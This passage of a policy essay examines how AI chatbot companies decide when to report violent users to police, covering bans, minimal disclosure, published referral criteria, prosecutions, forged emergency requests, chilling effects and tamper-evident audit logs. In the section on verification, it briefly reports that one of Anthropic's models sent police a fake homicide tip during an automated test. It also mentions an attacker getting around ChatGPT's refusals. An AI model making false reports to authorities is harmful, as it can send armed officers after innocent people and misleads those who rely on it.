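Ending a conversation can also do harm. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that doing so when someone is in crisis may amount to abandonment. They are writing about suicide, but the risks of suicide and of violence to others often overlap. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed herself, and the Florida State University suspect showed suicidal feelings in some conversations. A system that ends conversations about violence could end the only one in which a person has admitted wanting to die.

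The crisis protocol in Canada's Bill C-34 is better in one respect, because it combines the interruption with directions to human help. OpenAI could do the same before closing a violent chat. A person should also review the account before OpenAI pauses it, since several ended chats may be the clearest sign the company ever sees of a fixation.

### Does a ban make anyone safer?

A ban is easy to justify as a punishment for breaking the rules, but it is much harder to say whether it prevents violence. OpenAI describes "zero tolerance" for people who use its tools to assist violence, and it tells only the user about most of its bans for violence.

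Closing a user's account could reduce the risk in several ways. The user loses a source of practical help and perhaps of encouragement. Some people will be shocked to learn that a company took their words seriously, and will stop. For others, the effort of setting up a new account will be enough to break a habit.

None of this seems to have happened with the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who reportedly continued on a second account. A ban can also give an angry person another grievance.

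Whether a ban saves lives depends on what the company would otherwise have done. Suppose OpenAI bans 100 people who are planning attacks and 10 of them give up as a result. If it had kept the accounts open and watched them, it might have found enough new evidence for the police to stop 20. The bans would then have led to more deaths than watching, but to fewer if watching had stopped only five. Nobody has published figures for either outcome, and one well-known failure isn't enough to estimate them, because people who gave up after a ban don't appear in the news.

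Keeping a dangerous account open has serious drawbacks too. The company would still be serving someone it suspected of planning a murder, and any mistake by the chatbot could help that person. The company would also be secretly watching users who had done nothing illegal, which is close to police work. Restricting the account to harmless subjects would reduce the first problem but not the second.

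It is better to decide separately whether to ban the user and how to respond to the danger. Before closing an account over violence, the reviewer should decide whether anyone else needs to know, because the company may never see the user again. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent, the company can alert the parent, who sees the teenager every day. If the user is an adult and the case falls just short of a referral, the company could keep the file open and look for a new account over the following weeks. A return after a ban would count as new evidence, since the person has gone to some trouble to resume the same conversation.

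## Limiting what is disclosed and how it is used afterwards

A company that decides to tell the police about a user must also decide how much to tell them. A chatbot account may hold months of messages about the user's health, debts and family, and usually only a few of them concern the danger. *Over-disclosure* means giving more information, or giving it to more recipients or for more purposes, than is needed to avert the danger.

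A company discloses too much content if it sends a whole chat history when ten messages would do. Even if the content is limited, it can reach too many people, as in Baltimore County, where fifteen people received an alert triggered by a bag of crisps. The information can also be used too widely afterwards. For example, police might keep a harmless man's messages and consult them five years later when he applies for a firearms licence.

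After a company discloses a user's messages, they can pass from one agency to another. On 24 November 2026, a man in Namyangju, near Seoul, angry at Claude's answers, wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which passed them to South Korea's National Police Agency, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026). Korean police traced his internet address, and on 2 December local officers searched his flat for explosives while a special forces unit stood by. They found nothing. He said he had been swearing at the AI as a joke, and the police closed the case at the scene.

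Nobody outside the organisations involved can tell whether Anthropic sent too much. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026) notes that it is unclear which user details the FBI received, or whether Anthropic included earlier parts of the conversation and Claude's replies. It is also unclear whether Anthropic supplied the internet address at the start. The search came eight days after the message, although Anthropic reportedly contacted the FBI immediately. If the first report left out the address, Anthropic may have disclosed too little, since the police needed it.

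### What a referral needs to contain

Suppose a man sends a chatbot 412 messages in May. He asks about recipes, a rash, his overdraft and his daughter's trouble at school. He mentions that a friend is working without a visa, and he complains several times about a neighbour who blocks his driveway. At 9.40 p.m. on 28 May he writes that he will shoot the neighbour when the neighbour leaves for work at six the next morning. Reviewers find that ten days earlier he asked how to clean a revolver, and they decide to call the police.

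| Information | Send it now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The threat, word for word, with the time and time zone | Yes | The police have to judge the words for themselves |
| His three messages before it and three after it, with the chatbot's replies | Yes | They may reveal a joke, a story or prompting by the chatbot |
| The question about the revolver | Yes | He may have a weapon |
| His name, phone number, billing address and latest internet address | Yes | Officers have to find him tonight |
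| The neighbour's name and street | Yes | Officers may need to warn or protect the neighbour |
| A short note on urgency and doubts | Yes | The neighbour leaves at six, but nobody has confirmed that the man owns a gun |
| The earlier complaints about the neighbour | Not yet | The note can mention them, and the full text can wait for a warrant |
| The rash, the overdraft and the daughter | No | They have no bearing on the danger |
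| The friend's visa | No | It could get somebody else into trouble over an unrelated matter |

The police receive eight of his 412 messages, about 2%. The company preserves the rest so that the police can still obtain them with a warrant. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, the police can also require the company to keep the records for 90 days while they apply for the warrant. Cheon and colleagues recommend much the same division, in which the police first receive relevant excerpts and necessary identifying details, and need legal process for anything further.

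The decision is harder if the man also wrote on 26 May that he no longer wanted to be alive. Cheon and colleagues would send the police only the part about harming others and refer the suicide risk to crisis support. That seems too strict here, because officers approaching a man who may have a gun and may want to die need to know about both risks. One sentence in the note would be enough, and the company could withhold the conversation about his despair.

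Even a minimal disclosure may need to include the chatbot's replies to be useful. In the Palm Beach County case, in which a man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend, the police file contained his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. A company that selects the excerpt can leave out what its own product contributed, intentionally or not. A fixed rule that the company must disclose the nearby replies along with the threat would remove that choice.

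OpenAI's first warning in that case looks closer to a good minimal referral, because an officer could have acted on it alone. According to the arrest affidavit, as reported in ABC Color's *Condenan a un hombre en Florida que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato* (2026), the warning quoted the threats, including one to kill her before the end of the month. It also said that he had described a plan for a murder-suicide and claimed to be tracking her schedule.

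It is unclear whether OpenAI sent all two months of the analyst's ChatGPT messages at the outset or the FBI obtained some later through legal process. The messages were useful because detectives could compare them with those he had sent directly to the woman, as IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans To Murder* describes. That is a good reason for the police to seek a longer record once they are investigating, but a weaker reason for a company to volunteer one on the first night.

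### Contextual integrity

*Contextual integrity* is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004 and developed in a 2010 book. Under this theory, information should be shared according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Telling the employer breaks the norms of the consulting room, even though it doesn't make the problem public.

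The theory describes any flow of information by five elements:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty

Changing one element creates a new flow, which needs its own justification. When the company in the example calls the police, almost every element changes. The company is now the sender, the police are the recipient, and account details accompany the messages. The company's criteria, rather than the man's wish for an answer, now determine whether the information is sent. The information is also about the neighbour, the friend and the daughter, none of whom agreed to the chatbot's terms.

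A new flow of information can still be justified. Nissenbaum identifies what has changed, then weighs the effects on values such as autonomy and freedom, and on who holds power over whom. This is difficult to do for chatbots because there are no settled norms yet to measure the change against.

Cheon and colleagues propose that a company should use conversations only to provide replies unless it can justify doing more. They accept safety scans and reviews if the company discloses their scope and standards, but they demand strict conditions before anything goes to the state. One of their reasons is that companies have far more information and power than users. They acknowledge that the principle is a value judgment, not something they observed among users.

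The conclusion depends heavily on that starting point. Someone could start instead from social networks, where companies openly monitor posts, and ask why a threat should be more private when its writer types it to an AI. Someone who gives more weight to potential victims could accept the whole theory and still want more referrals.

### Eight criteria for a referral

Cheon and colleagues set out eight criteria for referrals. A referral that fails a *required* criterion is unjustified. One that fails a *presumptive* criterion is justified only under a narrow exception the company published in advance. Failing a *recommended* criterion leaves the user less protected but does not make the referral unjustified.

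| Criterion | What it demands | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| 2. Imminence | Harm that is about to occur | Presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | A person, place or group that is apparently at risk | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgement | A decision based on facts in the conversation, human review, and advance publication of the facts that count | Required |
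| 5. Recipient | Only risks to others go to the police | Recommended |
| 6. Minimisation | The company states what types of information it sends, and sends only what is necessary | Required |
| 7. Later use | The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish its writer | Recommended, for the state |
| 8. Notice | The company publishes its criteria and procedures, and tells the user about the referral once the danger is over | Required for publication, recommended for telling the user |

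The strengths draw on three sets of American rules: HIPAA's exception for serious threats, the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception, and California's rules for psychotherapists. For example, all three require serious harm, but only California's mention an identifiable victim.

All three comparators include imminence in some form, but Cheon and colleagues' criteria make it only a presumptive requirement, to leave room for the exception for concrete preparations. The criteria also require human review, which none of the three does. Cheon and colleagues give reasonable explanations for both departures, but the criteria are best read as a proposal about what companies ought to do, not a summary of what the law already expects.

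### What six companies tell their users

In October 2026 Cheon and colleagues collected public documents from six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. They analysed 27 documents, including privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and reports on government requests. They left out the seventh criterion because only the state can meet it. The table gives their findings on when each company may disclose, who decides and what it may send.

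| Company | When it may disclose | Who decides, and on what basis | What it may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Trained staff, who read the conversation and look at past behaviour | Personal data, including use of the service |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to people or property, or at its sole discretion | A good-faith belief, with no mention of a human decision | Inputs, outputs, actions and possibly more |
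| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury, or crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | A belief, with no mention of a human decision | "Limited information", which can include content |
| Meta | Seven kinds of situation, from emergencies to fraud | A good-faith belief, with no clear statement of who forms it | "Information" |
| xAI | To protect personal safety, rights or property | Not stated | What the user typed and Grok's replies |
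| Google | To protect rights, property or safety | A good-faith belief, with no mention of a human decision | "Personal information" |

xAI and Google do not name the police or any other authority as the recipient in these provisions. OpenAI is the only company of the six to describe the whole route from automated detection to referral, and the only one to exclude self-harm cases from police referrals.

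None of the six promises to tell users that it has referred them. Five promise to notify users when a government asks for their data, with some exceptions, and Google and Meta say they will do so after an emergency has passed. A Gemini user could therefore learn about a police request to Google, but Google does not promise to tell them about a report it made unasked. Companies could be more open about referrals, since OpenAI and Meta already explain in some detail which conversations lead to an alert to a parent or trusted contact, and who reviews them.

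The study's most important finding is that companies' own documents conflict. OpenAI's safety notice is much narrower than its privacy policy, which lets the company share personal data with governments when it decides that a user has broken its terms. OpenAI does not say which document prevails. Microsoft's documents similarly conflict over how much information it sends.

In Cheon and colleagues' first round, the evaluators treated the broad provisions as the companies' real scope, and on that reading no company limited referrals to threats to life. The researchers then changed the rule to give priority to the narrower, more specific provisions, and re-judged the seven results this affected.

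The second reading probably better describes what OpenAI's reviewers do each day, but the first better describes what OpenAI has promised, since the company would cite its privacy policy if a user complained about a wider disclosure. OpenAI could end the uncertainty by adding a sentence to that policy saying that police referrals follow the safety notice.

Press coverage of the Korean case shows the same confusion about Anthropic's rules. One IBTimes UK article cited the company's rule on serious harm to people or property. Another, *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*, cited its exception for emergencies that threaten serious physical harm or death. That exception comes from Anthropic's policy on government requests, and Cheon and colleagues decided that it did not cover reports the company makes without being asked. If it does cover them, Anthropic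 has both a broad and a narrow standard for the same decision.

Three evaluators, who also wrote the study, each made 48 judgements independently. All three agreed on 40 in the first round and on 41 (85%) after the rule change, and every disagreement was two against one. Six of the 41 agreements were easy because no company promises to tell users about a referral. Excluding those six, the evaluators agreed on 35 of 42 judgements (83%). They agreed least about minimisation, where all three gave the same verdict on only three companies. Ordinary users have little chance of working out what a policy allows a company to send if trained readers with shared guidelines can't agree on it.

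Agreement of this kind shows that the evaluators applied their guidelines consistently, but the guidelines themselves could still be wrong. The study also covers only what companies had published at one point in time, and a company with a vague policy may be careful in practice. Some of Microsoft's and Meta's documents apply to the whole company and may not have been written with chatbots in mind. The study leaves out Grok's use within the social network X and all companies outside the United States.

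### When a warning becomes evidence

A company that reports a user to prevent harm has no say in whether prosecutors later use the messages to prove a crime. Five cases from 2026 differ greatly in their outcome or current status.

| Place | What the user allegedly wrote | How the police learned of it | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee County, Florida | That she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office | From Anthropic | Felony charge, with no reported verdict |
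| San Antonio, Texas | Questions about a shooting at a primary school | From the FBI | Felony charge |
| San Francisco | That he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" | From Anthropic | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Palm Beach County, Florida | That he would kill his former girlfriend | From OpenAI, through the FBI | Guilty plea and eight years' probation |
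| Namyangju, South Korea | That he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | From Anthropic, through the FBI | No danger found, with possible charges under review |

The San Antonio man faced bail of $250,000, according to WBAP's *Man Arrested After AI Chats Detail Alleged Plan To ‘Shoot Up Kids’* (2026). It isn't certain that Anthropic reported him, because Freedom Bunker omits him from its count of the American users Anthropic has reported since August.

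In San Francisco, Anthropic banned the account but took four days to tell the police, Freedom Bunker reports, citing the San Francisco Standard. That is a long time if the company believed an attack was close. A company also has its own interest in acting when the threat is against its chief executive. The Stored Communications Act has a separate exception that lets a provider disclose messages to protect its own rights or property. Cheon and colleagues left this exception out of their criteria because it protects the company's interests rather than people's lives.

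The Palm Beach man is the only one of the five to have been sentenced. He was charged with aggravated stalking, written threats and unlawful use of a communications device, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* reports that the judge accepted his plea deal only after his former girlfriend agreed to it. His sentence includes two years of electronic monitoring.

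His written-threats charge came under the same Florida statute as the Lee County woman's, but he had also sent threatening messages to his former girlfriend, so the prosecutors did not have to rely on what he told ChatGPT. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether a message to a chatbot can break that law.

### Can a message to a machine be a threat?

The charge against the Lee County woman depends on whether her message took a form that another person may view. A prosecutor can argue that "may" requires only that someone could view it. Anthropic's terms reserve the right to report what users type, and its staff read her messages. According to Tom's Hardware, the conversation may well qualify.

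A defence lawyer can reply that, on this reading, the condition excludes almost nothing. An employee of some company could probably open an unsent email draft or a private note that a phone has copied to online storage. If that possibility is enough, the law covers almost everything a person types on a connected device. The company's safety review would also supply part of the offence, since nobody else was likely to see the words without the monitoring.

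The woman's state of mind also matters. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state can punish somebody for a threat only if they were at least reckless, meaning they consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes her as apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could read her chats. A jury that believes this may conclude that she was not conscious of the risk. This defence will weaken as more such cases are reported, because later users will find it harder to claim that they didn't know.

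The laws of other states pose different obstacles. California's criminal-threats statute requires that the speaker intend the words as a threat and that they put the victim in sustained fear. That may help explain why the San Francisco man faced no charge, although the prosecutors' reasons are not public. Texas requires that the speaker intend to produce an effect, such as putting people in fear or provoking an emergency response. A man who only asked a chatbot questions might not have had that intent.

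Whether a message counts as a communicated threat could also depend on the target. Somebody who tells Claude that he will bomb "your headquarters" is arguably speaking to Anthropic, as he would be if he said it to a receptionist there. Somebody who tells Claude about attacking a sheriff's office has no obvious reason to think the sheriff will hear. The Korean man's message therefore looks more like a communicated threat than the Florida woman's, even though he seems to have been less dangerous. Korean police were still considering whether the message could support a charge, because he wrote it in a private chat instead of posting it publicly.

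### Should a judge approve later use?

Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge review the matter before the state uses a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. The judge could ask whether the referral met the first four criteria and whether the person did anything beyond writing, such as buying a weapon. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes in the ordinary way.

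The proposal is modeled on a federal law on treatment for drug and alcohol problems, 42 U.S.C. § 290dd-2. The law bars the state from using treatment records against a patient in criminal proceedings without the patient's consent or a court order. People would avoid treatment if their records could be used to convict them, and the public benefits when they seek it. A person who tells a chatbot about violent thoughts may also be looking for help. But many users are not, and a chatbot company has no professional duty to care for its users, so the comparison supports the proposal only in part.

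In the Palm Beach case, the review would have changed little because the stalking charge concerned the man's conduct towards the woman, and the chats helped show his intent. The review would matter most in Lee County and San Antonio, where the reported accusations are almost entirely about what the accused typed to an AI.

A judge who reviews the conversation only at trial can't undo the police visit, arrest, night in jail and demand for bail that a person may already have gone through. It would be better to hold the review before the prosecutor files a charge or, after an emergency arrest, at the first hearing. American courts generally have to check within 48 hours that there was good reason for an arrest without a warrant, and the judge could consider the referral then.

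Prosecutors might object that a judge already checks the evidence and a jury decides whether the words were a threat, but neither normally considers whether punishing a private message will discourage other people from confiding. A legislature could address this more simply by treating a message to a machine as a threat only if the writer intended or expected another person to read it. This would protect someone who uses a chatbot as a diary and still cover someone who uses it to frighten the company's staff. The judicial review would be a useful second safeguard in states that keep broader laws.

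Neither reform would control every later use. Freedom Bunker cites a report in The American Prospect that Anthropic tracks some people's "concerning behavior over time" through a person-of-interest process. A company can therefore keep using a conversation after the police have closed the case, without any court involvement. A reasonable limit would be for such files to expire unless new evidence appears.

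### Forged emergency requests

Impostors have also obtained user data by pretending to be the police. In March 2022, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in mid-2021. In November 2024, the FBI warned that criminals were using hacked government email accounts to send such requests to American companies.

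Forged emergency requests work because a company can check a warrant with the court that issued it, but an emergency request may contain little more than an officer's word that someone will die within the hour. If a criminal sends the request from a hijacked police account, the sender's address looks right too. Someone could die if the company refuses a genuine request, but accepting a forged one could give a stalker his target's home address.

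The most useful check is for the employee to look up the police force's number independently, call it and ask a supervisor to confirm the request. The number in the message is not reliable, because an impostor may have supplied it. Some companies accept requests only through an online portal that verifies officers in advance, but an impostor can log in with a stolen password, so the call is still worth making when a request is unusual.

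Confirming each request by phone should be manageable for a chatbot company, since OpenAI received only about one emergency request a week in the first half of 2026 and each confirmation might take ten minutes. The company can also begin with the least information that would help, such as a current location, and release more after confirming the officer's identity. Notifying the user once the emergency is over can expose a forged request, though only after the disclosure, because the user will know that no emergency existed.

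This risk is lower for a referral because the company chooses whom to call. But a criminal who learns about a referral could pose as the investigating officer and ask for the rest of the chats, so the company should agree on a named contact and a case number during the first call.

The police also need to verify what they receive. According to Freedom Bunker, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a fake homicide tip during an automated test in July 2026, and the company told the police what had happened 81 days later. A dispatcher who calls the company back before sending armed officers would catch both a mistake like that and a prankster impersonating a chatbot company.

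### Do people say less when they expect a report?

A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear the consequences. Cheon and colleagues think uncertainty about referrals may have this effect on chatbot users, but they acknowledge that their evidence is about government surveillance and applies to chatbots only by analogy.

Most of this research concerns the period after 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored communications. Penney (2016) found that traffic to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after the revelations. Marthews and Tucker (2014) found a decline in searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. In a later survey by Penney, most respondents said knowing the government monitored online activity would make them more careful about what they searched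 for.

The first two studies are stronger evidence because they measured what people did, not what people predicted they would do. But most people can easily give up reading encyclopedia articles about terrorism, whereas someone who is lonely at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to and may keep using a chatbot despite the risk. The Snowden revelations also concerned mass monitoring by the state, while OpenAI refers only a few hundred users a quarter to the police. On the other hand, people reveal far more to a chatbot than they do in a search term, and a news story about the arrest of a "diary" writer is more vivid than one about an intelligence programme.

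Research on suicide is closer to the situation of many users. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2019 qualitative study by Richards and colleagues, which found that fear of coercive treatment was one reason patients didn't report suicidal thoughts at a medical visit before an attempt. This suggests that fear of intervention can keep people from speaking up even when a trained helper is in the room. The study is weaker evidence about people who think of hurting others.

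Referrals could also become less effective if users stay silent. Suppose 100 users write openly about attacks they are planning, and referrals stop 30 of these users. If fear of a report leads 40 of the 100 to write nothing, referrals would stop only 18 at the same rate. However, those 40 would also lose any help the chatbot was giving them, and some might abandon their plans. Others would move to a different service, and Wilkins points out that there are almost endless alternatives.

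Clearer rules about what a company reports might reduce self-censorship. A grieving or angry person who knows that the company reports only specific facts, such as a named target together with a weapon, has less reason to hold back everything else. Publishing the list of reportable facts would also help a careful attacker avoid mentioning them, but that risk seems acceptable, since the Tumbler Ridge attacker got around ChatGPT's refusals without any published list.

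There seems to be no published study of whether referrals have changed what chatbot users say. The companies could run one fairly easily. The Florida arrest made news on 5 October 2026, so Anthropic could compare how often users mentioned violent or suicidal thoughts before and after that date, in the United States and in countries where few people heard about the case. A larger drop in the United States would be evidence of a chilling effect, but it would not show how many of the people who stopped mentioning such thoughts had needed help.

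## Logging, audit and public reporting

A company needs suitable records to compare what users wrote before and after a publicised arrest, and to run most other checks on a referral system. An *audit log* is a protected record of who saw what, what they decided and why, and what they sent to whom.

Sources still conflict about who at OpenAI decided in June 2025 not to report the Tumbler Ridge account. A log entry written that week, naming who made the decision and who disagreed, would probably settle the question. If OpenAI has one, it has not published it.

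Staff can use a log to reconstruct a decision. The log also lists everyone who received wrong information, so staff can correct the mistake. The company can use it to answer someone who asks why the police came, and to measure how often its software and reviewers make mistakes.

### A model entry

The table fills in an entry for the invented case of the man who threatened the morning shift at his old warehouse.

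| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System version and score | Version 4.2 scored the message 0.93, and the threshold for review was 0.80 | Staff can look for other cases that the same version misjudged |
| Material seen | His last 60 messages and one photograph | Nobody can later blame reviewers for missing what they never saw |
| Facts for | He named the 6 a.m. shift, asked about the staff entrance and uploaded a picture of a pistol | Others can check the reasoning |
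| Facts against | No earlier threats, and the pistol may not be his | Reviewers have to look for an innocent explanation |
| Criterion met | Serious and imminent harm to an identifiable group | The company can compare the decision with its published rules |
| Milder responses considered | No crisis team was available before 8 a.m., and a ban would not protect the staff | Shows whether the police were necessary |
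| Decision-maker | Name, role and time (12.25 a.m.) | One person answers for the decision |
| Dissent | The threat assessor wanted a crisis worker to go with the officers | Managers can't later claim that everyone agreed |
| What was sent to whom | Nine messages, the photograph, his name and address, and a note on suicide risk, to the local police | The company can correct or limit the disclosure |
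| Outcome | Officers found him at home, drunk, with an air pistol | The company can learn from the case |
| Deletion date | Six years after the police close the case | The suspicion doesn't follow him for life |

Reviewers should write down the facts and their reasons before anyone knows the outcome, and add the outcome later as a separate entry. Otherwise hindsight will influence the reasons they record.

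Reviewers could not fill in eleven fields for every flag. At three minutes per entry, a million entries would take 50,000 hours. For the first review, the software can record the version, score, time and material shown, and the reviewer can choose a reason from a short list, such as "fiction" or "figure of speech". The full entry can start when a specialist takes over the case.

An entry on an open case should also name the person who must act next and give the deadline. In 2014 a London school referred a pupil to Prevent, the British government's programme to stop people from becoming terrorists. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) found that the pupil met a mentor once, and that the further meetings the police had commissioned never took place. In 2021 the former pupil murdered the MP Sir David Amess. Poor record-keeping was among the failings, although Anderson cautions that even faultless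 work might not have prevented a crime years later.

### Access and tampering

Reviewers need to see earlier entries about the account they are examining, but not to search the log by name. Analysts who measure error rates can work with codes instead of names. The system should also record every time someone opens an entry, so that there is a record if an employee looks up a former partner.

The company also has to be able to show that nobody has rewritten the log, and it can do this with a *hash function*. This is a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same string. The company chains its entries together by calculating

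Hₙ = h(Hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Here h is the hash function, Hₙ₋₁ is the string for the previous entry, and ‖ joins the two texts end to end.

Suppose a manager changes "credible" to "not credible" in entry 500 after an attack. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that the strings for entry 500 and every later entry no longer match the stored ones, because each string depends on the one before.

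A manager who controlled the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate the stored strings to match. The company can detect this by sending the latest string to an outside auditor every night. The string reveals nothing about any user, but an altered log will no longer produce it. An edit made before that night's string is sent would still go undetected.

Chaining can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that someone failed to log an event. The detection software can partly solve the second problem by giving each flag a serial number, so that a missing number reveals a missing entry, but this wouldn't reveal an unrecorded phone call to the police.

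### How long to keep a dismissed suspicion

In July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance workshop in Southport, England. His school had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, and each time the police closed the case without passing it to Channel, Prevent's early-intervention scheme. After a public inquiry reported in April 2026, the Home Secretary told Parliament that officials had considered the referrals individually when they should have seen a cumulative risk. The published statement, *The Southport Inquiry* (Home Office, 2026), also described poor recording and sharing of information among the agencies.

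If a company deleted every dismissed flag immediately, reviewers would be more likely to make the same mistake, because each would think they were seeing the user's first alarming message. But a log of dismissed flags is itself sensitive. In the worked example of rare events, first reviewers dismiss about 990,000 flags, and all but 180 of them concern harmless people. A thief who copied that log would have a list of nearly a million people whom software had flagged as possibly planning a murder, and a lawyer in a custody dispute might demand one person's entries.

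Old flags can also mislead reviewers. A crime writer may set off twelve flags for the same innocent reason, and twelve look worse than one even though the other eleven add almost no evidence. The reason for each dismissal is therefore more useful to the next reviewer than the number of dismissals.

Prevent is an example of how long such files can be kept. The police judged 87% of the people referred in 2023–24 unsuitable for Channel, according to Anderson. Rights & Security International, a campaign group critical of Prevent, says the police must usually delete records from the dedicated Prevent database after six years, but that copies can remain in other databases indefinitely. *New report reveals widespread data sharing and retention of Prevent referrals*, by Open Rights Group, which also criticises Prevent, instead describes six years as the minimum and 100 years as the possible maximum.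 A government-commissioned review in 2023, quoted by another critic, Prevent Watch, recommended that counter-terrorism police look into deleting cases marked "no further action" after three years.

There seems to be no research on how long a chatbot company should keep its records. The periods below are a suggested compromise. The company would first delete the user's messages and keep only a short coded record of the date, the type of concern and the reason for the decision.

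| Type of case | Keep the messages for | Keep the coded record for | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed at first review | 3 months | 1 year | Leaves time for an audit and for noticing a repeat |
| Escalated but not referred | 1 year | 3 years | The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after the ban |
| Referred to the police | Until any court case ends | 6 years after the police close the case | The person may want to challenge the referral |

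A one-year retention limit would have erased the first Southport referral before the third arrived. However, those referrals came from a school that knew the boy, so they resemble escalated cases more than software flags. American companies must also keep records past their deletion dates if the records are relevant to a lawsuit they face or reasonably expect.

The company should store the log separately from the data it uses for advertising or for training models. For statistics, it can *pseudonymise* the entries, which means replacing each account name with a random code and keeping the list that matches codes to accounts in a separate place. EU law still treats these entries as personal data, because someone with the list can identify the users. Destroying the list may not make the entries anonymous, because a row about a 15-year-old's threat to the only school in a small town could still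 identify the pupil.

Deleting old log entries would break a hash chain calculated from their full text. To avoid this, the company can add a random number to each entry, hash the two together and chain only the resulting hashes. It can later delete the entry and its random number but keep the hash. If entries were hashed without a random number, someone could guess the wording of a short deleted entry and check the guess by hashing it.

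### Two legal models

The EU AI Act's logging rules are a useful model, although they apply to high-risk systems and a chatbot company's monitoring probably isn't one. Article 12 requires developers to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

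Article 19 requires the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control. Article 26 requires the same of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law, particularly one on data protection, provides otherwise.

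A six-month retention period would be too short for reconstructing a case like Tumbler Ridge. A company could have deleted its June 2025 logs by the end of December, before the attack in February. The articles also deal mostly with what the AI system did, so a company could comply with Article 12 without recording why a reviewer dismissed a flag.

HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, has a better rule for recording what information leaves an organisation. Under 45 C.F.R. § 164.528, patients can ask for an *accounting of disclosures* from the previous six years. The accounting excludes many routine disclosures, such as those for treatment or payment, but Cheon and colleagues note that it includes disclosures made to avert a serious threat. Each entry normally gives the date, the recipient, the kind of information disclosed and the reason.

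The organisation usually has 60 days to reply, and the first accounting in any 12 months is free. The police can delay the listing of certain disclosures made to them if they state that listing them would be reasonably likely to impede their work.

A chatbot company could adopt this rule with few changes. Its main weakness is that patients have to ask, and people who don't suspect a disclosure rarely will.

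### Estimating missed cases

Suppose auditors draw 3,000 of the 990,000 dismissed flags at random, reread them and find nothing dangerous. The true rate of missed cases may still be above zero. If a share *p* of the dismissed flags is dangerous, the chance of drawing 3,000 harmless ones is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

The chance that the sample contains no dangerous cases falls to 5% when the rate of such cases, *p*, is about 0.1%. The chance is even lower at higher rates, so the auditors can put the upper limit at 0.1% with 95% confidence. A shortcut called the *rule of three* puts this limit at about 3 ÷ *n* when a random sample of *n* cases contains no dangerous ones.

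A rate of 0.1% across 990,000 dismissals still allows about 990 missed cases. In the worked example, the first reviewers had dismissed 180 people who were planning attacks. An audit of 3,000 flags would find none of the 180 about 58% of the time, and the company could then truthfully announce that its auditors had found no missed threats.

To lower the limit to 100 missed cases, the auditors would need to review a sample of 29,700 flags and find no dangerous ones, which would take about 2,500 hours at five minutes per flag. Sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely is more efficient. Suppose the tenth of dismissed flags with the highest software scores contains 150 of the 180 planners. A random sample of 3,000 from that group would include four or five planners on average, and would include none only about 1% of the time. The auditors would still need a smaller sample from the other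 flags, in case the scores were misleading.

The rule of three also assumes that auditors recognise every dangerous case they read. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises from 990 to about 1,240. Auditors who know only what the first reviewer knew are likely to repeat some of that reviewer's mistakes.

A company can also add invented cases to the queue without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers escalate 80 of 100 invented threats, their true rate for similar cases is probably between about 71% and 87%. Invented threats may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones, and the company has to intercept any that are escalated before anyone calls the police.

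Outsiders can run a version of this test on alerts to parents, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT. Testing police referrals from outside isn't safe, because a successful test could send armed officers to somebody's home, so the company has to test referrals itself or give an independent auditor access.

### When nothing happens afterwards

The effect of a referral is hard to judge even when the police report back. Without the visit, the man with the air pistol might have done nothing, or he might have gone to the warehouse with a real gun. The log would record a visit and no attack in either case.

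The reverse problem arises when a company does not report a threat. OpenAI decided not to report a Texas teenager, and he has been quiet in the months since. If the police had visited him, the company might now count those quiet months as a prevented school shooting.

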